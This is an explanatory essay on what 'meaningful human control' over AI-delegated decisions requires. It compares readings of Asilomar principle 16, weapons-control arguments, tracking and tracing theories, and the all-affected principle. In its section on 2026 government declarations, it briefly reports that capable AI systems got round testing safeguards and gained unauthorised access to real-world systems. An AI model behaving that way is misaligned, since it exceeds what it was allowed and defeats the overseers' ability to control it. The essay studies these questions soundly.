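# Meaningful human control over delegated decisions, by one responsible person or by everyone affected

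## What the demand for human control says and leaves open

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging decisions that people have handed, wholly or in part, to an AI system. The control must be more than nominal, so a decision fails the standard if a clerk simply signs whatever the machine produces. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. People now also use it, often shortened to "human control", in arguments about software that grants loans, ranks job applicants or flags welfare claims for investigation. Heads of government use similar words about the most powerful AI models.

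People who endorse meaningful human control disagree about what makes control more than nominal and about who must have it. One accountable official might be enough, each person affected by the decision might need a choice of their own, or all of those people might have to decide together. These demands are very different, but a call for "human control" is usually compatible with any of them.

### The wording of Asilomar principle 16

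One early and influential version dates from January 2017, when AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers met at Asilomar in California. The meeting led to the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 short statements. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, coordinated the work. More than 5,700 people have signed the list. The signatories include 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, according to *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution expressing the state legislature's support for the principles.

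Principle 16, "Human Control", reads: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The stated purpose is "to accomplish human-chosen objectives".

The word "humans" in principle 16 is ambiguous because English speakers use a plural noun without an article in several ways. "Humans have walked on the Moon" is true because twelve of them did. "Humans need oxygen" is a claim about every human. "Humans outnumber tigers" is true of the population but not of any individual. "Humans should choose" could have any of these meanings, and the rest of principle 16 does not settle which. The phrase "human-chosen objectives" is ambiguous in the same way, since an objective that only one executive picked is still human-chosen.

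### A lender and its applicants

Suppose a lender receives more loan applications than its staff can read. Its directors buy a scoring system from a software firm. The system estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. A credit officer reviews the refusals close to the cut-off and can reverse them.

Delegating a decision here means handing all or part of it to an AI system. In this case, the delegated decision is whether to grant a given loan. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on other people. The credit officer is the overseer, the person assigned to supervise the system or review its outputs. Each applicant is an affected person, a term for anyone whose interests a delegated decision changes, whether or not they use the system. An applicant's children may be affected persons too, though how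 many people the term should cover is a separate dispute.

The lender's directors chose how and whether to delegate this decision, but the applicants did not, and many of them may never learn that a score exists. Two people could agree on every fact about the lender and still disagree about whether it complies with principle 16, because one takes "humans" to mean the directors and the other takes it to mean the applicants.

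### Three readings and their logical form

A little notation makes the disagreement exact. Let C(h, d) mean that human h controls delegated decision d.

On the some-human reading, control is satisfied if, for each delegated decision, at least one human controls it:

∀d ∃h C(h, d)

The lender meets the demand for human control if the credit officer or a director really controls each loan decision. What counts as real control is a separate question, but applicants don't need to have any part in controlling the decisions.

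On the every-person reading, control is satisfied only if each affected person can choose for themselves. Let A(p, d) mean that decision d affects person p, and let K(p, d) mean that p can choose for themselves where d is concerned. The condition is then:

∀d ∀p (A(p, d) → K(p, d))

The lender fails if even one applicant has no choice. K has to be weaker than C. If two people apply for the last loan in this year's budget, they cannot both control who gets it, because both want it. But each can have a choice over their own part, for example whether a machine scores their application.

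On the collective reading, control is satisfied if the affected people decide together through a fair procedure. Let G(d) be the group of everyone whom d affects, and let F(G(d), d) mean that this group decides d by a fair procedure:

∀d F(G(d), d)

Under the collective reading, the group has control but its individual members may not. An applicant who votes against scoring and loses will still get a score, which is consistent with the collective reading but not with the every-person reading. A lender could also satisfy the every-person reading but not the collective one, by letting each applicant opt out of scoring without ever asking applicants as a group whether it should score anyone.

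The some-human formula has a consequence that its wording conceals. "For every decision there is some human in control" sounds like a description of control spread across many people. But the order of "every" and "some" matters, as it does in the difference between "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother". The concentrated version is:

∃h ∀d C(h, d)

This formula describes one human who controls every decision, and it entails the some-human formula. Suppose a single ruler controls all the AI systems in a country. For every delegated decision, some human controls it, and that human is always the ruler. A dictatorship therefore satisfies the some-human formula. It might do so more easily than the lender does, since a credit officer with two hundred files to clear by Friday may have less control over the AI systems than a ruler with loyal engineers.

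The some-human reading is still useful because it excludes a machine that nobody controls, and it is the right condition to start from for anyone whose main fear is such a machine. But it does not limit how much control one person can hold. A limit, such as a cap on the share of decisions one person may control, would be a new principle about the distribution of power, which principle 16 does not include. The every-person reading leaves a dictator sole control only over decisions that affect nobody else. The collective reading excludes dictatorship through the word "fair", so much depends on what that word means.

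Which reading is right depends partly on why one wants control. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several academics about principle 16 and got different reasons. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, connected control with responsibility, saying that without it, "it could be unclear who's responsible". For that purpose, one identifiable person per decision is enough. Susan Craw of Robert Gordon University worried about systems doing things for people that those people do not want. Making one official responsible does not address that worry, because the official may want something the applicant does not. Lin also doubted that every decision needs meaningful human control, and thought the answer depended on the kind of decision.

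### Four things that can be chosen

The notation above treats "controls decision d" as one relation, but a person can choose at least four things about a delegated decision. They can choose whether to delegate it at all. They can choose the system's objective, such as keeping defaults low or reaching borrowers whom other lenders turn away. They can choose the system's rules, which determine what data it uses, how it weighs them and where the cut-off lies. They can also choose the outcome of a single case, such as whether a particular applicant gets a loan.

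Principle 16 covers three of them fairly plainly. "Whether" refers to the choice to delegate, "how" plausibly includes the rules, and the closing phrase covers objectives. The principle does not mention the outcome of an individual case, which probably matters most to someone who has been refused.

Examples make the four easy to tell apart. In Conn's example, a driver who lets Google Maps choose the route keeps the objective and delegates the means. A car that also chose the destination, having worked out that its passenger wanted to eat, would have taken over the objective. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, described to Conn a robot that walks on legs. Its operator accepts that the machine will decide where each foot lands, as long as no footstep conflicts with a higher-level command. The operator has chosen whether to delegate but does not control the single outcomes. In some cases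 nobody could control them. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, pointed to algorithmic trading, where events move too fast for any human to respond. A trading firm can still choose whether to trade this way.

Different people control different parts of the lender's decision-making. The credit officer can reverse a refusal but had no say in buying the system and cannot change what it optimises. The software firm's engineers wrote most of the rules but never see an applicant. The directors chose to delegate and set the objective, and may not have read a loan file in years. If the lender allowed applicants to insist on a human decision, each applicant could choose whether to delegate their own case but would still have no power over the result. A regulator that forbids the use of postcodes controls only that part of the rules.

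Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, divide the process more finely. They want the public to take part in AI development and list the points at which it could. The first is what they call authorisation for the use case, or whether anyone should build and deploy an AI system in a given setting. The choice of training objective comes much later, after decisions about data, labels and the type of model. A group could win the vote at one of these points and have no influence at the others. They say that a small number of decision-makers currently make many of the consequential design choices centrally.

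A more common vocabulary sorts human roles by their position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case and produces a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual three roles. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Control in the loop is the strongest and the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping when cases come too quickly. A human over the loop can handle a large volume of cases but notices harm to an individual late. The vocabulary is useful for describing control over the objective and over a single outcome, but it has no obvious place for the choice of whether to have a loop, and it doesn't settle who the human should be.

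Putting the four objects of choice against the three readings gives twelve distinct demands, any of which someone might mean by "human control". For the lender they look like this:

| What there is to choose | At least one human | Each applicant | The applicants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | The directors decide to buy the scoring system | Any applicant can ask for a human decision instead | Applicants vote on whether the lender may score them |
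| The objective | The directors set a target for defaults | Hard to arrange, since one system serves one objective for everybody | Applicants vote on how to weigh losses against access to credit |
| The rules of the system | Engineers pick the inputs and the cut-off | Each applicant decides which of their data the system may use | An applicants' assembly approves the list of inputs |
| The single outcome | The credit officer can reverse a refusal | An applicant can turn down an offer but cannot grant themselves a loan | A panel drawn from the applicants rules on the case |

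In the column for each applicant, some kinds of control make more sense than others. It makes good sense for each person to choose whether to delegate, some sense for each to make choices about their own data, and hardly any for each to choose the objective of a shared system. The every-person reading is therefore most plausible as a demand about delegation itself, and anyone who extends it to objectives or outcomes needs to explain what each person would be choosing.

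### Greene's doubt about breaking the rule

Greene raised a more basic problem with principle 16. "It's not clear what it would mean to violate that rule", he told Conn. Humans create AI, so it is hard to think of an AI decision that no human, in some sense, delegated.

The argument comes close to a proof, but only on the some-human reading and only for the choice of whether to delegate. Every system has a builder and usually a buyer, so "some human chose to delegate" is true of nearly everything a machine does. On either of the other readings, violations are easy to find. The lender's applicants never had a choice, individually or collectively, and the same is true of the people affected by thousands of ordinary deployments. There would have been little point in writing principle 16 if nobody could break it, which is some reason to think the drafters meant more than the weakest reading,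 but not that they had settled on one of the others.

Greene gave the principle some content without specifying who the human must be. He suggested that people do not mind machines making decisions, provided that people have consciously decided which ones. A decision that passed to a machine without anyone noticing would then violate the principle. The credit officer who began by reading every file and now clicks "confirm" might be an example, because the lender's policy still describes a human decision and no one ever chose to delegate it.

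Greene expected even this version to become hard to apply as systems grew more flexible. A manager who asks an employee to solve a problem does not add that they must not murder anyone, break the law or spend all the company's money, because the employee fills in those limits. With a machine that behaves in an equally open-ended way, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" If so, the choice to delegate may also settle the other three choices, and a person who knowingly made the first may not have known what else they were handing over.

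### Principles 17 and 23 as partial answers

Principle 17 on the Asilomar list, "Non-subversion", also bears on the question of which humans should have control. Under it, anyone with "the power conferred by control of highly advanced AI systems" should use that power to respect and improve the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends. The principle evidently treats control over AI as power over other people too, which principle 16 does not mention. A ruler who used AI to rig elections would pass principle 16 on the some-human reading but fail principle 17. Still, principle 17 limits what the person in control may do without specifying who that person should be, and it applies only to highly advanced systems, which probably excludes a loan-scoring model.

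Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one ...". This principle comes closest on the list to naming everyone, but only as beneficiaries. It covers the "for the people" but not the "by the people" in the Lincoln phrase that Bachmann and colleagues borrow for their title. A single company that ran a superintelligence wisely and shared the proceeds would comply, even if nobody outside the company had any control over it.

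Other principles are more specific, but they differ on who should have control. Principle 8 requires that when an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, "a competent human authority" can audit the explanation, which is a some-human condition limited to competent people. Principle 12 gives people the right to access, manage and control the data they generate, which is close to the every-person reading but applies to data, not decisions. On whether to build superintelligence, the institute has since moved towards the collective reading. Its 2025 statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". This would give the public some part in the choice, although "buy-in" could mean anything from a referendum to a favourable opinion poll.

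### Government declarations in 2026

Wording from 2026 is no more precise than principle 16, so the principle's age does not seem to explain its vagueness. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026), a study of online communities formed around AI agents, found that the communities shared the term "human control" from the start, but its practical meaning differed sharply with each community's role.

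National leaders have since adopted the term. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal about frontier models, the most capable AI models. By the following day, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has one sentence on who should be in control: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

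The leaders then said that companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Members of the United Nations should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. These tasks fall to executives, evaluators and officials. The text includes no role for the people affected by a model's decisions, beyond a general appeal to "society" to act.

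The same office used a different word in its Finnish press release of that day, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which states the aim that the most advanced models stay "ihmiskunnan hallinnassa", in the control of humankind. Unlike "human", "humankind" leans towards the collective reading. It would be unwise to read much into a press officer's choice of noun, but it is easy to slip from one word to the other because the call does not distinguish them.

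The signatories also cited cases of a kind that Greene could not find in 2017, in which capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Someone gave those systems a task, but "unauthorised" suggests that nobody with the right to approve the access had done so. These cases look like violations of principle 16 even on its weakest reading, unless handing over an open-ended task counts as delegating whatever the system does to complete it. They also explain the call's emphasis, since leaders who fear that no human will be in control have a reason to postpone the question of which human should be.

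In the Future of Life Institute's own reply, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the recognition by heads of state that companies alone cannot manage the risks, and asked for "independent, binding oversight of AI". On this view, a company's chief executive could be the human in control and that would still not be enough.

Leaders of six countries, ten companies and several civil society groups went a little further in a declaration signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". Read generously, this is a clause against concentration, which the some-human formula lacks. But it only addresses what any one actor is able to do, not what it may do. The signatories also placed oversight with "competent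 national authorities" and referred to citizens as people to protect.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed human control of AI before the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives the core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The first of its four proposed guardrails is that "AI does what we want", and that the same "we" can notice when something goes wrong and "step in". In terms of the four choices, "what we want" concerns the objective, and "step in" concerns outcomes or the running of the system. "We" is ambiguous in the same way as "humans" in the Asilomar principles.

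*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript of the exchange, posted the same day by the member of parliament who had asked the question. For the first guardrail, Burnham said that there must be "control at every level" but did not explain who "we" were. For the second, on transparency, he said "we" meant "Governments and the public", who should both know about the risks. He therefore gave the public a clear claim to information but did not say whether it also has a claim to control.

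Burnham comes nearest to an answer in a written statement that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This specifies who should have control and rules out an unelected ruler, who would pass the some-human test. It also loosely fits the collective reading, since voters choose the government. But they choose between whole programmes and seldom decide on a particular delegation, and a model developed in one country can affect people in many others who have no vote there.

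## What theories of meaningful human control require, and of whom

The campaigners who first demanded meaningful human control over weapons were fairly specific about whose control they meant. Philosophers later extended the demand to cars, hiring software and much else, and their more general theories leave more room for dispute about who should have control.

### Control over individual attacks

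The argument first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises how states develop and use weapons. The group had noticed a contradiction in government policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and had thought this lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. The minister's promise excluded very little, because even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in the minimal sense that someone sets a few parameters of its mission.

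Article 36 asked the government to promise meaningful human control over individual attacks, which would require three things. The operator and the people planning the attack must have enough information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, and what the weapon will do in that area. The operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

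Article 36 (2016) later reduced the case to two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without clarity or awareness, is not in control in a substantive sense. Together they imply that there must be some human control and that it must pass a threshold. "Meaningful" refers to this threshold but doesn't specify where it lies, and the organisation said it offered the phrase to structure a debate. The button example comes from Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), which used it to criticise the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", since a person in either position can know only that a light has come on.

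The humans in control in this argument are soldiers and their commanders. The 2016 paper extends accountability to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology, but civilians appear in it only as people to protect. That makes sense in war, since an army doesn't ask for its enemy's consent. For weapons, it is natural to read "human control" as control by some human rather than by everyone affected. People seem to have kept this reading when they applied the phrase to lending and hiring, where the affected people are customers or fellow citizens and a deployer could at least ask for their consent.

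The demand also specifies what a human must control. Humanitarian law requires somebody to judge each attack by verifying the target and weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Article 36 worried that autonomous weapons would broaden what counts as one attack. A commander who released a machine over a whole province for a month could call the campaign one attack and claim to have judged it. In equally complex surroundings, the outcome is harder to predict when a weapon operates over a larger area or for longer, so the commander has less control.

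In an office, too, a requirement that some human control each decision can become easier to meet when more cases count as one decision. If a credit officer approves five hundred refusals with one signature, the requirement may be met if the batch counts as one decision, but not if each refusal counts separately. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". Some could then mean control over a weapon system and others control over its critical functions.

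As of late 2026, no treaty in force requires meaningful human control over weapons. States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they instructed a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The states left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

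### Whether the requirement amounts to a ban

If a human must decide every case, a system that decides cases by itself fails by definition. The requirement then looks like a ban on autonomous systems presented as a standard for them, because their deployers have no way to comply.

The campaign group Article 36 holds that states should prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, and fully autonomous weapons as such. But its version of meaningful human control allows a good deal of automation. One attack may include several target objects, and the 2013 paper discusses anti-missile systems on ships that already attack automatically. The argument for their lawfulness is that operators understand what the sensors react to and limit where and for how long the systems run. Article 36 wanted governments to define those limits, which would have been pointless if every automatic shot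 were forbidden.

Other versions are stricter or looser. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that some scholars insist that an operator decide to start each attack close to the time it happens, while another thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures preserve control through good planning. The objection succeeds against a rule that requires a human decision in each case, at least for systems designed solely to do without one, but it has little force against a rule about planning.

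Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, also reply more generally that designers can and should combine higher levels of autonomy with human control. This is possible only if a person can have control without making the decision, and they devote most of their theory to explaining what that control would consist in.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that having a person in the loop is not enough to define meaningful human control. That person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the most morally important ones, or may lack the information, options or psychological capacity to respond well. Holding such a person responsible would be unfair, and a court might find it hard to do.

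They therefore looked for a kind of control that can support responsibility, and found it in the debate about free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible only if they have a special power to act free of outside causes. On that view, perhaps nobody is responsible for a decision handed to a machine. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for acts with ordinary causes, as long as they have rational control over those acts. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call this "guidance control". Roughly, people guide an action if the process that produces it is their own and would respond to good reasons for acting differently. A driver who would brake for a child guides the car even on an empty road.

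Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this idea to machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

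Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a hiring system that can be used to test both. Candidates record video answers to set questions. Software trained on videos of current employees and their annual evaluations scores each candidate's suitability from facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists everyone above it for the next round. The employer wants to save on screening staff and increase diversity, and believes software is less prone to bias than people. Candidates never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer get an explanation of them.

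Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to what a thermometer does. Its mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks temperature. To test the hiring system in the same way, a tester takes a reason someone has for preferring one result to another, varies the facts relevant to that reason, and sees whether the score changes. The tester then varies irrelevant facts and checks that the score stays the same.

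The employer wants people who will do the job well, so a better answer should raise the score and a flatter voice should not affect it. But the software was trained on the current staff, and it may give higher scores to faces and voices like those of people whom managers already rate highly. If it does, and the current staff are much alike, it will work against the employer's wish for diversity. The system then fails the tracking condition even for the organisation that bought it.

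A candidate whose face moves little because of an illness has a reason to want the software to ignore facial expressions, and anyone it rejects has a reason to want an explanation. The system responds to neither reason. Whether this is a further failure depends on whether the candidates' reasons are among the relevant reasons.

The tracing condition, as Veluwenkamp (2022) breaks it down, requires at least one human in the system's design history or context of use who has the mental and physical capacities for their role and is adequately aware of that role and of their own responsibility. In the hiring case, the engineers may understand the model but regard its use as the customer's business, while the recruitment manager may accept responsibility for the shortlist but not know where the scores come from. The system then fails the condition, because no single person has both the understanding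 and the sense of responsibility.

The repair is modest. The employer trains the recruitment manager until the manager understands what the model measures and where it goes wrong, and makes clear who answers for the shortlist. The system now passes the tracing condition, even if ten thousand candidates know nothing about it. (Whether the manager has the time and power to change a result is a further test.)

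The difference between the conditions shows in their logical form. For a system s, tracing requires:

∃h (J(h, s) ∧ U(h, s) ∧ R(h, s))

J(h, s) means that human h takes part in designing or using the system, U(h, s) that h understands it, and R(h, s) that h is aware of their own responsibility for it. Tracking requires:

∀p (p ∈ P → T(s, p))

T(s, p) means that the system responds to person p's relevant reasons, and P is the set of people whose reasons count. The tracing formula is complete, and one person is enough to satisfy it. The tracking formula is incomplete until someone specifies who belongs to P. If P contains only the employer, tracking requires the system to serve one organisation. If P contains every candidate, tracking covers the same people as the every-person reading, but it concerns their reasons, not their choices.

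### Whose reasons, and which kind

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly specify whose reasons count. Their summary refers to the moral reasons of "the humans designing and deploying the system". That includes the software firm and the employer but omits the candidates, except in so far as a decent employer takes them into account. Unlike the some-human formula, it requires the reasons to be moral. A ruler's wish to stay in power is not a moral reason, so a surveillance system that served only that wish would fail this requirement, though a well-meaning ruler's system could still meet it.

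Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues drop the restriction to designers and deployers, and refer to whatever human moral reasons are relevant in the circumstances. They then ask how to identify the relevant human. They propose that designers specify a "moral operational design domain", the range of situations in which the system ought to operate, given people's values and social norms as well as its technical limits. This makes the choice of P explicit, but leaves much of that choice to designers unless someone else has the authority to make it.

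The most detailed work on the question concerns automated cars. The driver, the manufacturer, the regulator and the people who live beside the road all have reasons for wanting the car to behave in a certain way. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose work Veluwenkamp discusses, arrange reasons on a "proximity scale", according to how close they are to the behaviour. Suppose a driver intends to steer right to leave the motorway, so as to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. The intention to steer right is proximal, while the aim of doing well at work is distal. On their account, a system under meaningful human control should respond to reasons at both ends of the scale.

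A system can respond to the reasons of regulators and society in the same way. A speed limit reflects a legislature's reasons, and a car that keeps to the limit responds to them even though no legislator is present. Human control over a car could therefore increase while its driver does less of the driving.

But the scale orders reasons by their distance from the behaviour, not by their authority. Suppose a driver who is late for a flight wants to do 150 kilometres an hour, the legislature has set a limit of 120, and the people beside the road would prefer 80. The driver's reason is the most proximal, but that doesn't justify giving it priority. A theory that requires the car to respond to everyone's reasons still needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

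Veluwenkamp found that the word "reasons" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

Earlier writers had mostly explained tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which lie close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition are about normative reasons. Manipulated people still act on beliefs and desires, so in that sense their actions fit their motives, but they are not in control because those beliefs and desires no longer respond to the good reasons they have to stop. If the recruitment manager wrongly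 believes that confident speakers work harder, the hiring system will favour confident speakers if it tracks motivating reasons, but not if it tracks normative ones.

Veluwenkamp explains that this correction makes the framework depend on agent-relative reasons, like the special reason people have to visit their own grandmother in hospital. Many versions of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, treat normative reasons as agent-neutral, so that a fact that gives one person a reason gives everyone the same reason. If reasons are agent-neutral, a system that responds to one person's reasons responds to everyone's, and tracking cannot help identify who is responsible. Anyone who rejects agent-relative reasons therefore has to reject or revise the framework.

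A system can respond to people's reasons, whether normative or motivating, without giving those people control. Good parents respond to a toddler's normative reasons, but the toddler does not control what they decide. A hiring system could weigh every candidate's interests with perfect fairness and still reject any of them without consulting them. A candidate's protest need not change the result, because it need not change the facts that the system responds to. Tracking motivating reasons comes a little closer to control, since the system's behaviour then changes when the person's mind does. But advertising software can track a shopper's desires and use them entirely for the seller's ends. Control seems also to require that the person can settle what happens by deciding it. In the notation, T(s, p) entails neither C(p, d) nor the weaker K(p, d).

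A defender could reply that tracking is not meant to give control to everyone whose reasons count. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as control that makes an agent morally responsible for what the system does, and job candidates do not want to be responsible for their own rejection. The reply seems right, but it limits what the theory can establish. A system that satisfies both conditions has someone who can answer for it, and it gives proper weight to the reasons of whoever belongs to P. Those people may be owed nothing more, but any argument that they are owed a choice or a vote has to come from outside the theory.

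### Four candidates and five purposes

Philosophers who have analyzed the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word find at least four candidates for the human in control: the designer, the operator, the government and the subject (the person the system makes decisions about).

Designers choose whether to build a system, what data to train it on and what it can produce. They can prevent the system from existing by refusing to build it, which no operator can do. Operators work with the finished product, and their control is illusory if they cannot tell whether an output is right. Governments can forbid a use or attach conditions to it.

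The subject of a decision is the least obvious candidate for control, because a subject can have a kind of control that involves no power over the machine. A cyclist at a junction tries to make eye contact with the driver and rides on once she knows the driver has seen her. An automated car gives her no such signal, so she has less control over her own movements even if the car would have stopped. Information alone can give a loan applicant this kind of control, without a veto or a vote. An applicant who knows that each recent credit application lowers the score can decide not to make another.

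"Meaningful" can also describe the human rather than the control. In that sense, only people with the right abilities or training qualify, as a radiologist might for software that reads X-rays. This is a serious argument for leaving individual outcomes to experts. It is a much weaker argument for letting them choose whether to delegate, since patients don't need to know radiology to say whether they want software to read their scans.

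The choice between these candidates, like the choice between the three readings, depends on the purpose of control. The literature suggests five purposes.

If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, where to place the human is an empirical question. People should review outputs only if a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than the machine alone. If the purpose is responsibility, there must be someone to hold responsible, though accountability may sometimes need only an explanation of why the system produced one result and not another, which software can supply. A third purpose is dignity. Some people think that being killed by a machine is wrong in itself, however accurate the machine, and want a human to take the last step before the killing. People make similar arguments about end-of-life care. A fourth purpose is democratic engagement and consent, which requires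 people to understand a system well enough to accept or challenge it. The last is institutional stability, which aims to maintain people's trust in the institution.

Democratic engagement and consent belong in separate rows below, because people consent one at a time but engage in democracy together.

| Purpose of control | Can one overseer serve it? | What the affected people must be able to do |
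|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Yes, if the overseer catches more errors than they introduce | Nothing, though their complaints help to find errors |
| Responsibility and accountability | Yes, one identifiable person is enough | Nothing for responsibility; to hold someone to account, they need to learn the reasons for a decision |
| Morality and dignity | Yes, if the overseer really makes the decision | Disputed, since people differ about which machine decisions degrade them |
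| Consent | No, unless the person has authorised the overseer to consent for them | Each must be able to understand the system and refuse |
| Democratic engagement | No | They must have a shared say in the rules or the use of the system |
| Institutional stability | Yes, sometimes by appearance alone | Nothing, although their trust is the aim |

An overseer can serve most of these purposes, which helps explain why so many rules require one. The exceptions are consent, which fits the every-person reading, and democratic engagement, which fits the collective reading. Someone who wants human control for the sake of consent will think the lender's credit officer is irrelevant, however careful the officer is.

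The purposes can also conflict. Having a human make the final decision for the sake of dignity may make the decisions less accurate. Institutional stability is the purpose that fits meaningful human control least well, because a ceremonial overseer might reassure the public, and the concept is supposed to exclude such overseers.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. The goals must not be certain to come about anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it. They call whoever sets the goals an "entity", which can be a person, a company or something as loose as a research community. Whatever the entity uses to reach its goals is a "system".

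Control in this sense has four requirements. The entity must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances the environment produces. Chin and colleagues call this capacity "requisite variety", after a law from cybernetics. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must agree well enough with those of the whole.

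One definition of control uses a function f, where f(g, s) = yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity controls a goal g if it has a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. Control in this sense always belongs to someone and concerns some goal, so the question "Are humans in control of this lending system?" is incomplete until it specifies which humans and which goal.

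In the lender's case, the same system can keep the directors in control of their goal while an applicant loses control of a goal that was within her reach. Suppose the directors want fewer than three per cent of loans to end in default. The system scores applicants on their repayment histories and refuses those who fall below a cut-off. The directors can move the cut-off if defaults rise, so they can reach their goal. Now suppose an applicant wants a mortgage that she could afford to repay, but the score underrates her. She doesn't know there is a score, so she cannot find out why she was refused or what to change. If every other lender buys the same software, she cannot get the mortgage elsewhere either.

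Chin and colleagues state that, in the same situation, one individual or group can be in control while another has lost it. In one of their examples, a lorry driver steals the load he should be delivering, so he controls the load and the delivery company does not. They apply the same reasoning to governments. Voters keep a government's goals close to their own because they can remove it, but a government can restrict the people in turn, for instance by limiting what they may say. If AI helps those in power to do this, the government gains control and the people lose it, a loss that would not count under the some-human formula.

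But a group can lose control without any other person or machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If one of these services failed, many firms could lose control of their own goals at once.

The definition applies whether a goal is good or bad, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge, so the thief with the lorry is in control just as an honest driver would be. It can therefore show that the applicant has lost control, but not that the lender has wronged her. The thief also loses control if the company gets its lorry back, but he has no grounds for complaint. To identify which losses of control matter, we need to know whose goals should count in the decision.

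## Working out who is affected and who is owed a say

One long-standing answer, which political philosophers call the all-affected principle, is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If this is true, the some-human reading is too weak, because even a careful overseer leaves the affected people with no say. Critics reply that the principle would give far too many people a say, or that being affected is the wrong kind of reason for having one.

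### The all-affected principle

The principle goes back to a Roman maxim in Justinian's code of law. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, translate it as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". According to Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, the maxim began as a rule of private law and had nothing to do with elections.

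The modern version comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have "the right to participate in that government". He doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he also saw that under it two residents of one city might need votes on different matters, because one has children at school and the other owns land that the city wants to rezone. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affect them so much. Dahl did not think he could simply dismiss the idea.

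Dahl was writing about governments, but a broader wording of the principle also covers firms. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) states that people "relevantly affected" by a decision ought to have some influence over it. Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, suggests that a decision relevantly affects people when it puts their interests at stake. By this test, Icelanders should have no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they should have some say over the hair spray that Waco's teachers use if it destroys the ozone layer.

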